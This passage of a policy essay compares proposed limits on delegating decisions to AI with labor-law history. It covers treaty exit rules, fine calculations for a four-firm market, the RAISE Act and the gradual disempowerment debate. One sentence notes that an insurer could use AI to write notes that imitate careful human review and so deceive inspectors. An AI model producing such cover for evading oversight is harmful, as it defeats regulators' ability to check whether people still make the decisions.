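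Later proposals have similar problems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favors having accredited outside bodies certify individual AI systems. Companies would have a reason to take part because certification would ease access to foreign markets, but a certifier that depends on developers for income would have the same conflict of interest as a factory auditor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposed treaties and warns that checking compliance may become harder if computing power spreads. Dasdan notes that data centers' electricity use is at best an indirect sign of AI development, because data centers also do other work.

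Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such a treaty should end. The nuclear, naval, biological-weapons and environmental treaties in the study include rules for a state to leave, but none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends limiting the computing power used to train AI for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. An end date is easy to verify, whereas a condition that closely tracks the real risk, such as progress in safety research, may be hard to verify.

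Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a data center for the most advanced AI. The notice would give signatories time to respond before an outsider caught up. A state that ratifies Convention No. 193 must stay for up to ten years and then give a year's notice. Neither Finke's treaty nor the convention would stop companies from handing decisions to the AI they already have.

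### When AI makes a firm five times as productive

The size of AI's advantage determines how much of the labor record still applies. In the earlier four-firm example, a firm that broke the limit made a quarter more than its rivals. Suppose instead that a firm delegating its decisions to AI makes five times as much as one where people decide, for the same extra cost of 2, and that total revenue is still 100.

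| Firms that delegate | Each firm that keeps people deciding earns | Each firm that delegates earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | – |
| One | 12.5 | 60.5 |
| Two | 8.3 | 39.7 |
| Three | 6.3 | 29.3 |
| All four | – | 23.0 |

A firm that breaks the limit alone now makes 5 of the 8 units on the market and earns 60.5, which is 35.5 more than under mutual restraint. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to be about 355 to deter breaches. That is more than three times the revenue of the entire market, and no firm could pay it. A regulator would need to catch far more breaches or use a different penalty, such as withdrawing an insurer's license.

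Holdouts also become much harder to tolerate. If one firm stays outside the agreement, the other three earn 12.5 each, compared with 23 each with no agreement. They can tolerate one holdout only while delegation raises output by less than about 35%.

A voluntary pact among the four firms also fails if they need a year to respond to a breach. With next year's profit again weighted at 90%, the breaker gains 35.5 at once and suffers later losses worth only 18 today, even if detection is certain. If the firms can respond within a month, the breaker gets only a month of extra profit, and they need to detect about one breach in six for the pact to hold.

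If customers spend more in total as the product becomes cheaper, the firms may not want restraint. When all four delegate, each earns more than 25 once total revenue passes 108, an 8% rise in spending. With that rise and five times the output, the price would still fall by 78%. Unlike the Staffordshire potters, firms in a growing market might all be glad to delegate under competitive pressure, and their customers would probably be glad too.

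Nobody has shown that delegating decisions to AI multiplies output by five in a typical industry, and the advantage will differ between decisions. A bank that approves a million small loans a year saves a great deal by letting AI decide. Its board makes perhaps a dozen major decisions a year, and keeping those with people would cost the bank little. Labor history is therefore a better guide for a law that reserves a few important decisions for people than for one that keeps people in charge of routine work.

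### Who would fight for the rule?

The women and children whom the early Factory Acts protected could not vote, and neither could most of the men who worked beside them. But the mills could not run without these workers, and the men could strike. Votes played a larger part in later laws, as in Belgium after 1893. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken workers' bargaining power. Dockworkers, for example, could not close a port by striking if the port could run without them.

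This suggests that limits on delegation will be easier to win while employers still depend on people, and that existing limits will become less secure as that dependence declines. When a contract expires, a studio that no longer needs human writers can let the negotiations fail.

Ordinary labor standards may even speed up delegation, because they raise the cost of employing people but not the cost of using machines. Under Convention No. 193, a platform has to explain to a rider why it closed their account. If it uses a delivery robot instead of a rider, it owes no one an explanation. This doesn't justify leaving riders unprotected, but a government that wants people to keep their jobs might also have to tax machines or lower taxes on wages.

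States also compete over security, and the labor precedents are less helpful there. A country that shortens its working day may lose textile orders and recover later, but a country at war may fear defeat if it waits for humans to approve AI decisions. Governments set aside most of their labor laws in the First World War, when they thought survival required it. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. A treaty limited to civilian uses could still cover banks, insurers and employers. But armies and companies can use the same models, so governments may resist inspections that reveal how their best models work.

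Labor standards also took years to establish. Half a century passed between the first British factory law and the Act of 1853, which closed the last big loophole in the textile mills' working day. Convention No. 193 took three years from the ILO's decision to consider it to its adoption. Finke puts China's best AI models only about seven months behind those of the United States, so the main rivals' relative positions could change several times during a three-year negotiation.

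Delay matters more if delegation is hard to reverse. A mill owner who had to stop employing children could hire older workers, but an insurer that dismissed its claims staff ten years ago would have to train new people and might have nobody left to teach them.

### A few suppliers of models and chips

AI should be easier to regulate than Victorian sewing in one respect, because leading AI models can't be trained at home the way clothes could be sewn there. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. Similarly, the American match tax had to reach only 16 factories.

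New York's RAISE Act takes advantage of this concentration. From January 2027, large AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Early factory laws also had size thresholds. The 1802 Act covered mills with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers, and the 1867 law put most workshops with fewer than fifty workers under weaker rules. Those thresholds left out thousands of small employers who did the same kind of work as large ones. A revenue threshold for AI developers leaves out fewer of the firms that matter, although a new company with billions from investors but little revenue would fall below it.

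The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. More importantly, the law regulates those who build the models, while competitive delegation happens among those who use them. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many firms and states can use even the most advanced systems. A legislature could ask developers to keep records showing when a customer's system issues final decisions without review. But a customer who runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in those records.

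AI could also make inspection much cheaper. One system could read every file at an insurer and pick out reviewers who never disagree with the software, which no team of human inspectors could do. If this raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the necessary fine in the fivefold example would fall from 355 to 71. But the insurer could also use AI to write notes that look like a careful reviewer's. Inspectors would also need access and training. According to a union account on Bot Populi, Spain's law on disclosing workplace algorithms has been little used because neither unions nor labor inspectors can handle such complex tools. American employers also fiercely opposed a proposal to give workers access to platforms' source code, according to the same account. The final convention requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

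### Would well-aligned AI solve the problem?

Some critics doubt that these limits are necessary. Tom Davidson of the AI research organization Forethought is skeptical that people would gradually lose control if AI were well aligned. One reason for doubt is that people with loyal and capable AI advisers could see a harmful trend early and ask for help to stop it. They would still own companies, vote and write the laws. People can also delegate a task without giving up power, just as a shareholder who leaves daily business to a manager can still dismiss the manager.

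But the case for gradual disempowerment does not depend on disloyal AI. Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* replies to common objections. In Kulveit's experience, people often argue that one part of society will keep serving them by assuming that another part still does. For example, they may expect governments to restrain companies without explaining why governments would do so once they no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

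Kulveit's reply is a strong argument against the hope that good advice would be enough. In the four-firm market, an honest adviser would tell each manager that all four firms would be better off if they all held back, but that the manager should delegate anyway. The same advisers might also help the firms draft an agreement and check one another's compliance, which has usually been the expensive part. The shareholder comparison works only while shareholders can tell whether the manager is doing a good job and have someone else to appoint. If people can still judge and replace the AIs they rely on, they could delegate a great deal without losing control.
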